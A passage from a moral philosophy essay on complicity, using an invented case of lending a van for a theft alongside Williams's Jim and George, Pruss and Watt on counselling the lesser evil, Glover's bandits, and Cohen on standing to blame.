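A utilitarian might reply that Jim would be letting nineteen people die out of squeamishness. Williams calls this a powerful charge, but he doesn't think it can show that Jim would be wrong to refuse. The utilitarian is treating Jim's horror as just an unpleasant experience, which would count for little beside nineteen lives. But if Jim believes that shooting the man would be wrong, his horror expresses that belief. Calling the feeling unpleasant or self-indulgent doesn't show that the belief is false.

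Even so, Williams supposes that the utilitarian is "probably right" about Jim, though not about Williams's other case, in which a chemist is offered a job in weapons research. But he denies that Jim could find this out just by comparing results. Jim has to start from the difference between killing someone and doing something that leads Pedro to kill, and then ask why that difference seems to matter less here.

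Part of the explanation may be that the man Jim shoots would have died anyway, and that the villagers want Jim to accept. Suppose the captain instead asked him to shoot a child from the next valley, who was in no danger. Jim could still save many lives by taking one, but he would be treating the child much as Lot proposed to treat his daughters. A doctor who kills a patient for his organs treats the patient in a similar way. So we can agree with Williams about Jim without accepting a general rule that people should do a lesser wrong to prevent a greater one.

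On the view that Anscombe rejected, Jim would be a murderer if he refused. A class handout from MIT OpenCourseWare suggests that a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, might instead think Jim's refusal as wrong as Pedro's act but blame Jim less, because his motives are less bad. Anscombe would probably reject this too, since it still implies that Jim would do wrong by declining to kill an innocent man.

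### Telling a murderer to steal

Ben might avoid stealing anything himself and instead persuade Ana to steal rather than kill. Catholic writers call this "counselling the lesser evil" and disagree about whether it is permissible. Pruss (2017), in *Counseling the lesser evil*, describes someone who says to a would-be murderer, "Don't kill me: here, take my laptop!" Many people feel strongly that the speaker does nothing wrong. But taking the laptop would still be theft, so he seems to be recommending a theft, and even intending one.

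Pruss defends the speaker with the principle of double effect. This allows an act with a foreseen bad effect if the act isn't wrong in itself, the person intends only the good effect, the bad effect isn't the means to it, and the good is great enough to justify the bad. Applied to Ben, who wants Ana to choose between going home, stealing and murdering without choosing murder, the argument runs as follows:

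1. When people deliberate and end up favouring one option over another, they typically don't choose the option they favour less.
2. It is good to favour a better option over a worse one, even if both are bad.
3. Ben's aim is that Ana should not choose murder, which is a good aim.
4. His means is to get her to favour theft over murder. This is good, by step 2, and likely to work, by step 1.
5. He foresees that she will probably steal, but he doesn't intend it, because his plan would succeed just as well if she went home.
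6. Preventing a murder is important enough to justify allowing a theft, and Ben has no better way to prevent it.

Step 1 includes the word "typically" because some people are irrational and some have circular preferences. Step 5 works like the test that separated Ben from Christine, the temp agency manager. Christine's plan would fail if the escort agency did nothing wrong, but Ben's would turn out even better than he hoped if Ana did nothing wrong.

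Ben could influence Ana by mentioning the resale value of the tools, how much harder the police work on murders than on thefts, or how much more sinful murder is. Pruss thinks the argument even covers suggesting a theft she hadn't thought of, or unlocking a safe so a killer can rob you instead. He says he isn't very confident of any of this. He later defended a version of the argument in *Counseling Lesser and Proportionate Evils* (2018), which also applies it to bribing officials who wouldn't otherwise do their jobs.

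### Does favouring theft mean planning to steal?

Helen Watt objected to step 4 in a comment on Pruss's post. Good people also favour theft over murder, if that only means recognising that murder is worse. But recognising this won't divert a would-be murderer unless he also plans to steal, makes it possible for himself to steal, or at least entertains the temptation. Watt thinks each of these is wrong, so an adviser who intends any of them intends something wrong, even if the theft never happens. In her example, a commander may tell out-of-control soldiers not to massacre their captives, but he may not suggest mutilating them instead.

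Pruss replied with a simple model of deliberation. Once Ana favours theft over murder, she has no reason to go on thinking about murder, so it drops out. She still has to choose between stealing and going home, and Ben can hope that she goes home. Pruss thinks it would be wrong for her to treat theft as a live option in contrast to doing the right thing, but not in contrast to murder. He imagines a man brainwashed so that he can only steal or murder, and suggests that stealing would in some sense be praiseworthy for him. Watt answered that a person can deserve praise for trying to avoid the worse of two wrongs and still make a wrong choice, which nobody else should intend.

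In her later article, Watt applies the same view to someone who advises a gunman to shoot only at the legs, or to pick a victim who isn't a child. She considers this formal cooperation, and therefore wrong, however good the motive. Similarly, in *Cooperation and Immoral Laws*, Watt (2012) thinks legislators who can't ban every abuse may reasonably seek to ban some, but finds it much harder to defend rules that permit the rest or give instructions for carrying them out.

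The objection is stronger against advice that makes the lesser wrong more tempting than against advice that only discourages the greater one. If Ben tells Ana how hard the police work on murders, he gives her a reason not to kill anyone, and she could act on it by going home. If he talks up the price of second-hand drills, he gives her a reason to steal. This advice works by making theft more tempting, so it is hard to say that he doesn't intend the temptation. Pruss could reply that Ben wants theft to seem more attractive only in comparison with murder, but Ben can't control what Ana compares it with. Once she is thinking about the price of drills, going home may look less attractive too.

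Watt's view has trouble with another case that she and Pruss discussed. Alice is about to murder Bob, and Carl offers himself in Bob's place. Many people would call Carl a hero. On Pruss's view, Carl acts well because he intends only that Alice favour killing him over killing Bob, a preference Pruss considers neutral. Watt suspects that Alice would have to form a new plan to murder Carl, and she can't see how Carl could rightly intend that. She admits the case still confuses her.

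People who doubt that intending a wrong is always forbidden can avoid this dispute. They can say that Ben does want Ana to steal, because he thinks she will otherwise kill, and that he is not at fault for wanting this.

### From advice to assistance

The philosopher Kenny Pearce asked Pruss whether the same reasoning would let people assist with the lesser evil. Handing over a laptop goes beyond giving advice, because it helps the thief to get it. Pruss replied that everyone thinks you may give your wallet to a man who points a gun at you. He considers this only material cooperation, because you intend the wallet to be within the man's reach, which is morally neutral, and you don't intend him to steal it. Watt similarly allows serving a drink to an angry drunk who might otherwise become threatening, because the server wants to avoid trouble and the man's getting drunk does nothing to further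 that aim.

But Ben's case differs from the wallet case because the tools aren't his to give up. A closer comparison is a bank clerk who gives a robber other people's money because the robber has threatened to shoot a customer. Hardly anyone would blame the clerk, so a threat to life seems to justify helping someone take other people's property as well as giving up your own.

The theologian James Bretzke goes further in the magazine *America*. In his example, Tom is waiting with a shotgun for his neighbour Dick, who has driven over Tom's lawn. When Harry can't talk Tom out of it, he points out that death would end Dick's suffering, whereas Dick would mourn the loss of his prize rose bushes every day. Tom wavers, and Harry joins him in hacking down the roses. Bretzke thinks Harry acts well because, unlike Tom, who wants to hurt Dick, he intends to save Dick's life. Pruss, by contrast, says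 that nobody in the debate about counselling thinks people may do the lesser evil themselves. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Harry probably doesn't wrong Dick by cutting down his roses if Dick would gladly trade them for his life.

Bretzke also warns that people may invent a greater evil to excuse a lesser one they already wanted to commit. For example, if Harry had always hated those roses, he should check carefully that the shotgun was loaded and the greater danger was real.

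### Clean needles and the soldier's question

Sometimes a helper can't replace a wrong with a different one but can make it less harmful, an approach called harm reduction. It has the same structure as the rule that a murderer should at least be gentle.

Bretzke's example is advising drug users to use clean needles. He reports that Cardinals Jean-Marie Lustiger and Georges Cottier argued that if a person with HIV was unlikely to abstain from sex, it was permissible to advise them to use condoms to protect an uninfected partner. Catholics disagree more about whether a programme may hand out needles or condoms, since doing so supplies the means as well as the advice.

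Someone who thinks drug use is wrong can still see a difference between giving a drug user a clean needle and helping Ana with Ben's van. If the user would otherwise inject with a dirty needle, the clean one mainly prevents infection, whereas Ben's van in the original case would mainly help Ana get the tools. The difference disappears if the user has no needle and would otherwise have gone without the drug.

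Pruss thinks counselling a lesser evil should usually be private, because public advice may encourage people who weren't going to do anything wrong. He said this partly in reply to another question from Pearce, who asked whether Catholics should try to reduce abortions by promoting contraception among people unlikely to follow Catholic teaching. Pruss added that his argument doesn't cover someone who intends to prevent conception. For public needle programmes, much depends on whether they attract new drug users or only protect existing ones, which is an empirical question.

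Lepora and Goodin's book opens with a much harder case. Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, had just given a medical information session in a poor, war-torn country. A young soldier asked her whether he should use condoms when committing rape, and she answered yes.

Soyo_Kim (2025), in *Lepora and Goodin (2013) On Complicity and Compromise (1)*, quotes Lepora's reflections on this answer. She had no doubt that the soldier had a duty not to rape, but she thought that if he was going to, it was better for the woman not to suffer an infection or an unwanted pregnancy as well. She wondered whether she should have lied about how well condoms work, in the hope of deterring him, or whether saying nothing would have been any better for anyone. She also wondered whether her answer made her complicit.

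For Lepora and Goodin, complicity requires an actual or potential causal contribution to the wrong. If the soldier would have raped someone whatever she said, her answer could reduce the harm without contributing to the rape. If fear of disease was holding him back, her answer might have removed an obstacle and so contributed to the rape. She couldn't know which was true. Lepora and Goodin also allow that complicity may be the best option in a bad situation, so she might have been right to answer yes despite the risk.

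Silence would have left any victim exposed to infection. A lie might have deterred him, but if it failed, it would have made him more dangerous. The safest answer was probably that he must never rape anyone and must never expose anyone to infection. Watt could accept this answer because it contains only prohibitions.

In *The Tortured Patient*, Lepora and Millum (2011) consider a state that is going to amputate a prisoner's limb as a punishment. A surgeon can do it in an operating theatre under anaesthetic, or leave it to an untrained official in the public square. The surgeon would make the cut herself, so she is closer to Jim than to someone who lends a van. Lepora and Millum think that complicity in torture is sometimes right overall, and that a doctor should consider the consequences, what the prisoner wants, and how complicit she would be. She is less complicit if she acts because the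 prisoner asks her to, and not because the torturers do. Her own promotion shouldn't count in favour of helping. The consequences include wider social effects. For example, a state that can find willing surgeons might order more amputations.

### When helping looks defensible

In the most defensible of these cases, the greater wrong is almost certain without the help, and attempts to dissuade the wrongdoer have failed. The victim ends up no worse off than without the help, and the help doesn't encourage others to do wrong.

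| Case | Greater wrong or harm almost certain? | Dissuasion has failed? | Victim no worse off? | Others not encouraged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry cuts down the roses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lot offers his daughters | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |
| A surgeon amputates the limb | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Lepora answers the soldier | Unclear | Unclear | Probably | Unclear |
| Ana makes her original request | No | No | No | No |

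The condition about certainty is stricter than a simple comparison of expected severities. With the invented severities used earlier, the theft scores 10 and the killing 1,000. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that Ana will kill the neighbour if Ben refuses, and that if he lends her the van she will certainly steal and certainly not kill. Refusing then has an expected severity of 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, compared with 10 for lending. Lending has the lower expected severity whenever the chance of murder is above 1 per cent.

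But the calculation assumes that Ben must either lend the van or do nothing. If he thinks there is a 2 per cent chance of a murder, he should warn the neighbour and ring the police, which would protect the neighbour without sacrificing his tools. And if Ben gave in to every threat that might be serious, Ana could get the van for any theft by hinting at a murder. Augustine had the same worry about powerful people who threaten to do worse. Still, requiring near certainty may be too strict when the threatened wrong is so much graver. If there were an even chance of a murder and nobody else could stop it, Ben would have a strong case for lending the van.

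The condition about the victim also needs some flexibility. Suppose Ben could save the neighbour only by helping Ana steal from someone in the next street. That person would lose £500 through no fault of their own, but Ben could repay them, and most people would think a life worth the loss. Nobody could have repaid Lot's daughters for an assault, so the condition is much stricter when the lesser wrong is violence than when the victim loses only property.

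Ben may lend Ana the van if she really will kill the neighbour otherwise, he can't talk her out of it, and the police can't arrive in time. This is consistent with his reason for refusing her before. He refused because the theft would injure the neighbour, and lending the van is now the only way to save the neighbour from a far worse injury.

None of this applies when Ana only wants the tools. She isn't planning to murder anyone, so the theft wouldn't replace a greater wrong. Dissuasion hasn't failed either, since Ben may be able to stop the theft by keeping the keys to his van. If he refuses to help, the neighbour might keep both his life and his tools, so helping would leave the neighbour worse off. And if Ben helped her because theft is less wrong than murder, he would have the same reason to help every other thief who asked.

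## Does refusing matter if the wrong will happen anyway?

Until now, Ben could hope to save the neighbour's tools by keeping his keys. Suppose he can't. Ana's cousin Leo also has a van, lives ten minutes away and never asks what she wants it for. She argues as follows:

1. If Ben refuses, Ana will borrow Leo's van and take the same tools from the same shed within the hour.
2. So the neighbour will be no better off.
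3. Refusing will cost Ben something, if only because Ana will sulk all evening.
4. Nobody has a reason to bear even a small cost to stay out of a small wrong unless someone is better off as a result.
5. So Ben has no reason to refuse.

Ben can dispute the prediction about Leo, or he can deny that a refusal has to make someone better off.

### A scientist and a hundred bandits

Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, discusses a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but he correctly points out that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover notes that this argument would also excuse working as a hired killer or as a torturer for the police, since someone will always be willing to do those jobs.

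People often confuse this excuse with the claim that one person's act makes too *little* difference to matter. A gift to famine relief won't end the famine, but it may save a life. In other cases the effect on each person really is tiny. Glover imagines 100 villagers sitting down to lunch, each with a plate of 100 beans. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each takes one villager's lunch. The next week they have moral doubts, so each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. Nobody can tell the difference between 100 beans and 99, so each bandit goes home believing that he has harmed no one. But the villagers have lost all 10,000 beans again, and each bandit has eaten 100, as he did the week before.

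Glover concludes that when many small acts add up to a noticeable harm, we should count each act as a fraction of that harm and not as zero. If Ana took £1 worth of screws from each of 500 sheds, perhaps no owner would notice, but she would still have taken £500 worth.

This principle doesn't help Ben with Leo. A bandit who stays at home leaves 100 beans in the village, but if Ben stays at home, Leo's van replaces his and the neighbour keeps nothing.

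Ben might ask instead what would happen if everyone lent vans to thieves. Glover doubts that this helps, for a reason he takes from the philosopher David Lyons. A full description of the act includes the fact that the thieves could easily have borrowed another van, and if everyone lent vans to thieves like that, there would be about the same number of thefts. If we leave out what other people are going to do, following the test can lead to disaster. A country might disarm because it would be good if every country did, and a neighbour that had kept its weapons might destroy it.

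Glover thinks side effects are a better reply. A scientist who turns down the weapons job may find more useful work, influence his colleagues, and campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and works slowly on purpose, he has to deceive people every day, and he may come to despise himself. Refusals can also encourage other refusals, because acts of moral independence, Glover writes, "help to create a climate where social pressures are less".

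Sometimes the side effects are too weak to justify refusing, as when the scientist is obscure and has a large family and no other prospect of work. Glover thinks we should then accept that it makes no difference whether he takes the job, rather than look for an absolute rule against it. He adds that it may be better not to publicise such cases. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes, explains that people would otherwise use bad versions of the argument to rationalise terrible behaviour. Ben has reason to be careful with the argument, since Ana can tell every van owner in town that somebody else is about to say yes.

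### One chance in ten

Ben may also be less certain about Leo than Ana is. Leo's van might be at the garage, or Leo might for once ask what it's for. Suppose Ben thinks there is a one in ten chance that his refusal will stop the theft. Then:

expected loss prevented = 0.1 × £500 = £50

This leaves out what Ana would gain from the tools, because she has no right to them. If Ben would pay £5 to avoid an evening of sulking, the £50 easily outweighs the sulking. On these figures, refusing is worthwhile whenever the chance of stopping the theft is above 1 per cent. So it isn't enough for Ana to say that she will *probably* find another van, because Ben would have to be at least 99 per cent sure of it.

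The one-in-ten figure covers only the chance that Leo lets her down. Even if he doesn't, the delay gives the neighbour an hour to come home and Ana an hour to think again. Leo may hesitate when he hears that Ben said no. And Ana may pay more attention to a friend who won't help her than to one who disapproves while handing over the keys. If these effects added 5 percentage points to the chance of stopping the theft, Ben's refusal would prevent an expected loss of £75.

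Ben could easily exaggerate such effects. In *Utilitarianism for and against*, Williams complains that people who appeal to remote effects ask for very little evidence when those effects support the respectable answer. He doubts, for instance, that one lie weakens everybody's disposition to tell the truth. If Ben's honest estimate is that refusing has a one in a thousand chance of stopping the theft, his refusal prevents an expected loss of only 50p, and he will need another reason to refuse and put up with the sulking.

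### "Only not through me"

The Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn says in his *Nobel Lecture* (1972) that an ordinary brave person refuses to take part in the lie. The lie may come into the world and even rule it, but "only not through me".

The lie he meant was the official falsehood of the Soviet state. Solzhenitsyn thought violence could not last without lies to conceal it, and that an established regime often asks its subjects only to join in the lying. One refusal withholds a little of what the regime needs, though it won't bring the regime down. In this respect the lie is more like the beans than like Leo's van. Glover himself says Solzhenitsyn's example did more good in Russia than anyone can calculate.

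The rule applies even when refusing does no good. If Ana uses Ben's van, it carries the tools, even though Leo's would have done just as well. So on Gardner's account Ben would still be complicit, like someone who lent a burglar tools the burglar could have managed without. Katz takes a similar view of purchases that contribute to a wrong without making a difference to it.

Glover accepts that people who live by Solzhenitsyn's rule are often admirable, but he thinks the rule is mistaken. It requires people to avoid taking part in wrongdoing even when others will probably suffer as a result. It also depends on the view that causing harm is worse than deliberately allowing the same harm, which he doubts. He illustrates what is wrong with being possessive about one's own virtue by retelling a story from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. A wicked old woman is in a lake of fire. She once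 gave a beggar an onion, so her guardian angel holds out the onion to pull her to heaven. Other sinners grab hold of her, and she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers. The onion breaks, and she falls back into the fire.

The story is a good criticism of someone who protects their virtue in ways that harm other people, but Ben's refusal doesn't harm the neighbour. By Ana's own account, the neighbour loses the same tools whether Ben refuses or not. The refusal only inconveniences Ben, who has to put up with Ana, and Ana, who has to walk to Leo's. Glover's criticism is much stronger when refusing makes things worse for a third person.

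### George's job offer

Refusing might well make things worse in Williams's case of George, from *Utilitarianism: For and Against*. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health and can't find work, so his wife supports the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on without George. He also knows that if George declines, the job will go to a man with no scruples, who would probably push the research along faster.

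We can change Ben's case to match. Suppose that if Leo lends his van, he will also come along, and he and Ana will take £600 worth of tools instead of £500. Ben still has a one in ten chance of stopping the theft by refusing.

| What Ben does | Chance of theft | Loss if it happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lends the van | 1 | £500 | £500 |
| Refuses | 0.9 | £600 | £540 |

Refusing now raises the neighbour's expected loss by £40. Ben could solve this by warning the neighbour, but George can't ring anyone who could close the laboratory.

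A utilitarian would tell George to take the job. Williams objects that this ignores George's integrity, by which he means more than honesty. He argues that our moral relation to the world depends partly on our sense of what we can live with, so a person who treats that sense as just another unpleasant feeling loses touch with who he is. If George took the job because of what another chemist would otherwise do, he would spend his working life on something he opposes.

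Glover replies that people can overrule a moral feeling without losing their integrity. He might be revolted to hear about experiments on animals, then think about what the experiments contribute to medicine and decide that his first reaction was excessive. Moral feelings are also hard to tell apart from habits. An atheist whose parents always took him to church may feel guilty about lying in bed on a Sunday, and his guilt may feel just like a believer's.

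George's horror of chemical weapons can't by itself show that the research is wrong, since people have been equally horrified by harmless things. But if he has good reasons for opposing it, integrity may explain why those reasons matter especially for how he spends his own life. He still has to weigh them against his family's needs. The more his children suffer, the harder it is to say that his integrity should come first.

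### Is it self-indulgent to refuse?

In a later essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, Williams considers the charge that people who refuse in such cases care more about their own purity than about anyone else. He limits the discussion to cases where it is beyond reasonable doubt that the worse outcome will follow if the person refuses. People often reply that we can never be sure of this, a reply he dismisses as a "cop-out".

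Williams argues that self-indulgence is a matter of motive. A generous person thinks about what somebody needs, but a self-indulgent one thinks about his own generosity and enjoys the thought of expressing it. Similarly, a man might act out of concern for his image of himself as a great Tristan rather than out of love for Isolde. A utilitarian has the same fault if he abandons a person who depends on him, supposedly for the general good, because he likes to see himself as a virtuous utilitarian. A man who gets himself killed doing what he believes is his duty may be foolish, but he isn't self-indulgent, perhaps partly because he bears so much of the harm himself.

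Solzhenitsyn (1974), in *Live Not by Lies*, warned that some people who refused to lie would lose their jobs for a time. George's refusal would harm his wife and children as well as him.

Glover draws a similar contrast with Jim, whom the captain invites to shoot one villager to save nineteen. If Jim says he can't bring himself to do it, he shows a fine trait that has too strong a hold on him. If he says he has read an article by Bernard Williams and must preserve his integrity at the cost of nineteen lives, he is behaving like the woman with the onion. Glover thinks Jim would be mistaken in either case.

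So a person's motive for refusing doesn't show whether the refusal is right. Ben is being self-indulgent if he keeps his keys so that he can tell the story at dinner, but not if he keeps them because he can't stand the thought of helping to rob the man next door. In both cases, the neighbour has an equally good claim not to have Ben's van used to rob him. Williams admits that it can be hard to tell which motive a person has, even in one's own case.

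### What is wrong with helping when it changes nothing?

In *Cooperation, also with evildoers*, Pruss argues that the effects of helping can't be the whole objection to it. He imagines a doctor in a concentration camp who selects the prisoners too sick to work, knowing that the Nazis will gas them. The doctor says that somebody else would have done it and chosen more people to die. If that is true, and people objected to his help only because of its results, they should stop worrying once they learn that he saved lives. But even those who think he was justified would agree that if he could have saved as many people without taking part, he should have done so, however inconvenient it was.

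Ben has that kind of alternative. The neighbour fares equally badly whether or not Ben helps, and Ben would lose only a pleasant evening by refusing, so even a fairly weak presumption against helping could be reason enough to refuse.

Pruss offers several reasons for the presumption. People who work together share in what they do, which is good when the task is good and bad when it isn't. He thinks being responsible for evil is bad for a person, whether or not it feels bad. Suppose you wake up with amnesia and learn that you are one of two twins. One has severe pain every evening from an illness, and the other has murdered five people and got away with it. You would surely hope to be the ill one. He also thinks that a helper harms the wrongdoer by making her responsible for more evil, that justice calls for evil plans to fail, and that being an evildoer's pawn is beneath a person's dignity.

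Some of these reasons are weaker when Leo is waiting. Ana will be a thief whichever van she drives, and her plan will succeed even if Ben refuses to help. The remaining reasons are mostly about Ben's own responsibility and dignity, which could bring back the charge of self-indulgence.

A better reason for Ben to refuse is that the neighbour would have a complaint against Ben if Ben's van carried off the tools, but not if Ana used Leo's. Suppose the neighbour had told both men in confidence that he was ill, and Leo was bound to blurt it out by evening. Ben should still keep the secret that afternoon. Leo's indiscretion doesn't cancel what Ben owes the neighbour, and neither does the availability of Leo's van. Glover would presumably ask what good Ben's silence does, and if only better results count, it may do none. But most people don't think a duty to someone disappears because another person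 is about to violate it.

Pruss thinks some such help is permissible. For example, he thinks someone may work for an organisation where some colleagues make unwarranted claims in the publicity material, if that person doesn't intend the wrongs and isn't too closely involved in them.

### Does the reason weaken as the wrong gets smaller?

Ana mentions that the theft is a small wrong, but her argument would work equally well for a large one. If she wanted Ben's van for a killing, and Leo would lend her his for that too, her argument would still imply that Ben has no reason to refuse, because refusing would change nothing. Anyone who thinks Ben should refuse even then must accept that there can be a reason to stay out of a wrong one can't prevent. It would be odd if that reason applied to killing but not at all to theft.

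Ben's reason to stay out can still be much weaker for theft. As before, its strength is severity times closeness, and his reason to help has a strength of 1 if an evening's goodwill is at stake or 100 if his livelihood is. Leo's van makes Ben's help less essential, so suppose closeness falls from 0.4 to 0.2.

| Ana's plan | Severity | Reason to stay out | If goodwill is at stake | If his livelihood is at stake |
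|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a few screws | 0.01 | 0.002 | May help | May help |
| Take £500 worth of tools | 10 | 2 | Must refuse | May help |
| Kill the neighbour | 1,000 | 200 | Must refuse | Must refuse |

The result for the tools and an evening's goodwill depends on how much Leo's van reduces the closeness of Ben's help. If it reduced the closeness to 0.05, Ben's reason to stay out would have a strength of only 0.5, and he could lend his own van to keep Ana happy. Nobody knows how to choose between these figures. The availability of Leo's van therefore weakens the claim that Ben *must* refuse, especially if he is certain that Ana will get it. It doesn't affect the claim that he *may* refuse, since the van he would be lending is his.

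The chance of preventing a wrong also matters less when the wrong is smaller. A one in ten chance of saving the neighbour's £500 tools is worth £50, while the same chance of saving a 50p pen is worth 5p.

A small wrong can deserve more resistance when it is part of a large one. Solzhenitsyn warned students that living by the truth would make their lives much harder, because even their tests were full of lies. Accepting a harder life would be a lot to ask of someone just to avoid one false answer on an exam. It is more reasonable to ask if the regime depends on millions of people giving such answers, since each of them is then responsible for a share of something terrible.

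Graver wrongs can also give people stronger reasons to take part. The camp doctor might save lives by making the selections himself, and George might slow down the development of a weapon. Ben, by contrast, can't save the neighbour anything by lending Ana his van, unless Leo is also planning to fill his own.

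## Must someone who refuses to help with a theft treat every wrong alike?

Ben's refusal to help with a theft commits him to something in other cases, but to much less than Ana may think. She may say that he also has to refuse to help with every other wrong, including white lies, pocketed pens and clothes from factories that mistreat their workers. Since hardly anyone lives like that, she concludes that he isn't serious.

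### What one refusal commits Ben to

With the invented figures used earlier, Ben's reason to refuse is the severity of the wrong (s) multiplied by the closeness of his help (c). He must refuse when this is greater than his reason to help (h), which includes whatever he would lose by refusing:

s × c > h

If this holds for the theft, it also holds for a more serious wrong with the same c and h, because the left side gets bigger and the right side doesn't change. So if Ben must refuse to help with one wrong, he must also refuse to help with any graver one, as long as his help would be equally close and his reason for helping equally strong.

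The result assumes only that a graver wrong gives a stronger reason to refuse when nothing else changes, so it doesn't depend on multiplying. That assumption fits the principle in *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right* that graver wrongs call for stronger negative responses.

The constraint applies in only one direction. Even if Ben must refuse to help with a killing, he may not have to refuse to help with a theft, because s is smaller for theft and s × c may fall below h. When c is 0.4 and h is 1, Ben must refuse to help with any wrong whose severity is above 2.5 and may help with any wrong below that.

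| Must Ben refuse to help with theft? | Must he refuse to help with a killing? | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | Yes, but monstrous |
| Yes | No | No |

A longer list of wrongs allows more consistent policies. If Ben ranks ten wrongs without ties, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to decide which he must refuse to help with. Only 11 of them obey the constraint, one for each place the cut-off could fall. Two of those 11 treat all ten wrongs alike, by refusing to help with all of them or none. When Ana tells Ben that he must choose between these two, she ignores the other nine.

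The constraint covers only what Ben *must* refuse. Where he may help or refuse, he can follow his tastes. For example, he might refuse to lend his phone for a white lie because he hates lying, but pass Ana a pen from the office cupboard even if he thinks that is slightly worse.

People who seem inconsistent because they refuse to help with a lesser wrong but help with a greater one often face different consequences for refusing. A man who won't give a shoplifter a lift but drives a getaway car for an armed gang has probably been threatened. If the same threat would also have made him drive the shoplifter, his choices are consistent.

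### A shirt made with forced labour

Ana has a better example. Ben won't lend her the van, but he is wearing a £10 shirt made with forced labour. That is close to slavery, which Ben considers far worse than theft. He seems to be refusing to help with the lesser wrong while paying for the greater one.

Ben can reply that buying a shirt is much further from the wrong than lending a van. Suppose forced labour has a severity of 900 and his reason to buy the shirt has a strength of 1. He must then refuse to buy it only if the closeness of his help is above 1/900, or about 0.0011. Lending the van had a closeness of 0.4, which is 360 times that threshold.

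But Ben can easily pick a figure that suits him. Suppose instead that the factory has 50 forced workers, who each work 3,000 hours a year and together make 100,000 shirts in that time. Each shirt then takes 1.5 hours of forced work. If we count small shares of a harm as fractions rather than as zero, as Glover did with the bandits' beans, Ben's shirt accounts for all of that time. He wouldn't lock someone in a room to sew for an hour and a half to save a few pounds.

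Ben might point to several differences between the shirt and the van. He can check whether a difference is a justification or only an excuse by asking whether he would accept it in a case of theft.

Distance itself fails this test, since Ben wouldn't lend Ana the van to rob a shed in another country. But a distant factory usually has many more people between it and the customer, which can make the customer's contribution less direct.

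Ignorance is a better justification. A shopper often knows only that some shirts are made with forced labour, much as a hardware shop knows only that some of its crowbars will go to burglars. But ignorance doesn't justify Ben's purchase if he could easily find out and chooses not to, just as it wouldn't justify a sale by a shop that asked customers not to mention what their crowbars were for.

Alternatives matter because they change what Ben would give up by refusing to buy something. If a similar shirt from a company that checks its suppliers costs £3 more, his reason for buying the cheaper one is that it saves him £3. If he needs a phone for work and every phone on sale contains suspect minerals, he has a much stronger reason to buy one anyway. He would reason the same way about theft, since he might lend the van to save his livelihood but not to keep someone's goodwill for an evening.

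Ben may also doubt whether buying a shirt counts as helping. In an argument Hurka discusses, the philosopher Andrew Sepielli says that people who can't decide between two moral views should consider how serious a wrong they might commit under each view, as well as how likely each view is to be true. So even if Ben thinks buying the cheap shirt is probably innocent, he should consider paying the extra £3, which would be wasted if he is right but would keep him from paying for forced labour if he is wrong.

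Suppose none of these differences justifies buying the shirt. Ana has then found a real inconsistency, but it doesn't follow that Ben should lend her the van. He could become consistent either by lending it or by buying different shirts, and the need for consistency doesn't determine which he should do. He has much better grounds for thinking that he shouldn't help rob his neighbour than for thinking that the shirt is harmless, so he should buy different shirts. Even if he never does, it is better for him to refuse to help with one of the two wrongs than to help with both.

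### "You did the same yourself"

Two years ago, Ben claimed £500 from his insurer for a bicycle that nobody had stolen. Ana knows this and says it leaves him in no position to object to her theft, though she doesn't say it makes the theft right.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen discussed replies of this kind in *Casting the First Stone* (2006), a paper about who can and can't condemn terrorists. It opens with an Israeli ambassador's statement that "nothing can justify the deliberate targeting of innocent civilians". A person can accept this statement and still question whether the ambassador is entitled to make it. Cohen distinguishes two ways of challenging a critic's standing. One is to point out that the critic has done something similar or worse, and the other is to point out that he shares responsibility for the act he condemns. Ana makes the first challenge when she mentions the bicycle.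 She could make the second if Ben owed her £500 and she was stealing the tools because he wouldn't pay.

R. Jay Wallace, another philosopher, argues that people who blame others take on an obligation to examine their own conduct. A hypocrite criticises others while protecting himself from the same criticism, as if his interest in avoiding blame mattered more than theirs. This violates people's equal standing. If Ben calls Ana a thief but still thinks his insurance claim was clever, she can fairly object. He could answer her by admitting that the claim was fraud and paying the money back.

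People can fall short of their principles without being hypocrites. Isserow and Klein point out that most people's words and actions sometimes don't match, because they change their minds or give in to weakness of will. Perhaps Ben once thought insurance fraud hurt nobody and is now ashamed of it.

Severity also affects a person's standing to blame others. Someone who has broken a promise to have lunch can still condemn a murderer. If all wrongs were equal, as the Stoics held, it is hard to see how anyone who had ever done wrong could condemn anything. If wrongs are ranked by severity, Ben's £500 fraud can weaken his standing to blame Ana for a £500 theft much more than his standing to blame a killer.

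But Ben can have a reason to refuse even if he has no standing to blame Ana. He can say "not for that" and keep his keys without accusing her of anything. His reason is that the tools belong to the neighbour, who didn't lose his claim to them when Ben lied about a bicycle. Similarly, a man with a conviction for drunk driving still shouldn't hand his car keys to a drunk friend. If his own offence cancelled his reason to refuse, each wrong he committed would free him to help with more of the same kind.

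This holds even if Ben is still cheating his insurer and keeps the keys only because he wants to look respectable. That would make him a hypocrite, but he would still be right not to lend the van. If he owes Ana £500, he should pay her. She may then have no reason to steal the neighbour's tools.

### One refusal, many other responses

Ben can refuse to help with both a theft and a killing and still think the killing is worse. Similarly, a shopkeeper might refuse further credit both to a customer who owes £50 and to one who owes £5,000 without thinking the debts are equal. Ben should also be willing to give up far more to avoid helping with the killing.

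Ben's other responses can vary more visibly with the severity of the wrong. Hurka notes that guilt can be more intense or last longer. If Ben gave in and lent the van, he might feel bad for a month about the tools, but he should feel far worse, and for far longer, about a death. He might spend ten minutes trying to talk Ana out of stealing, but he should be ready to sit up with her all night, warn the neighbour and let down her tyres to stop her killing someone.

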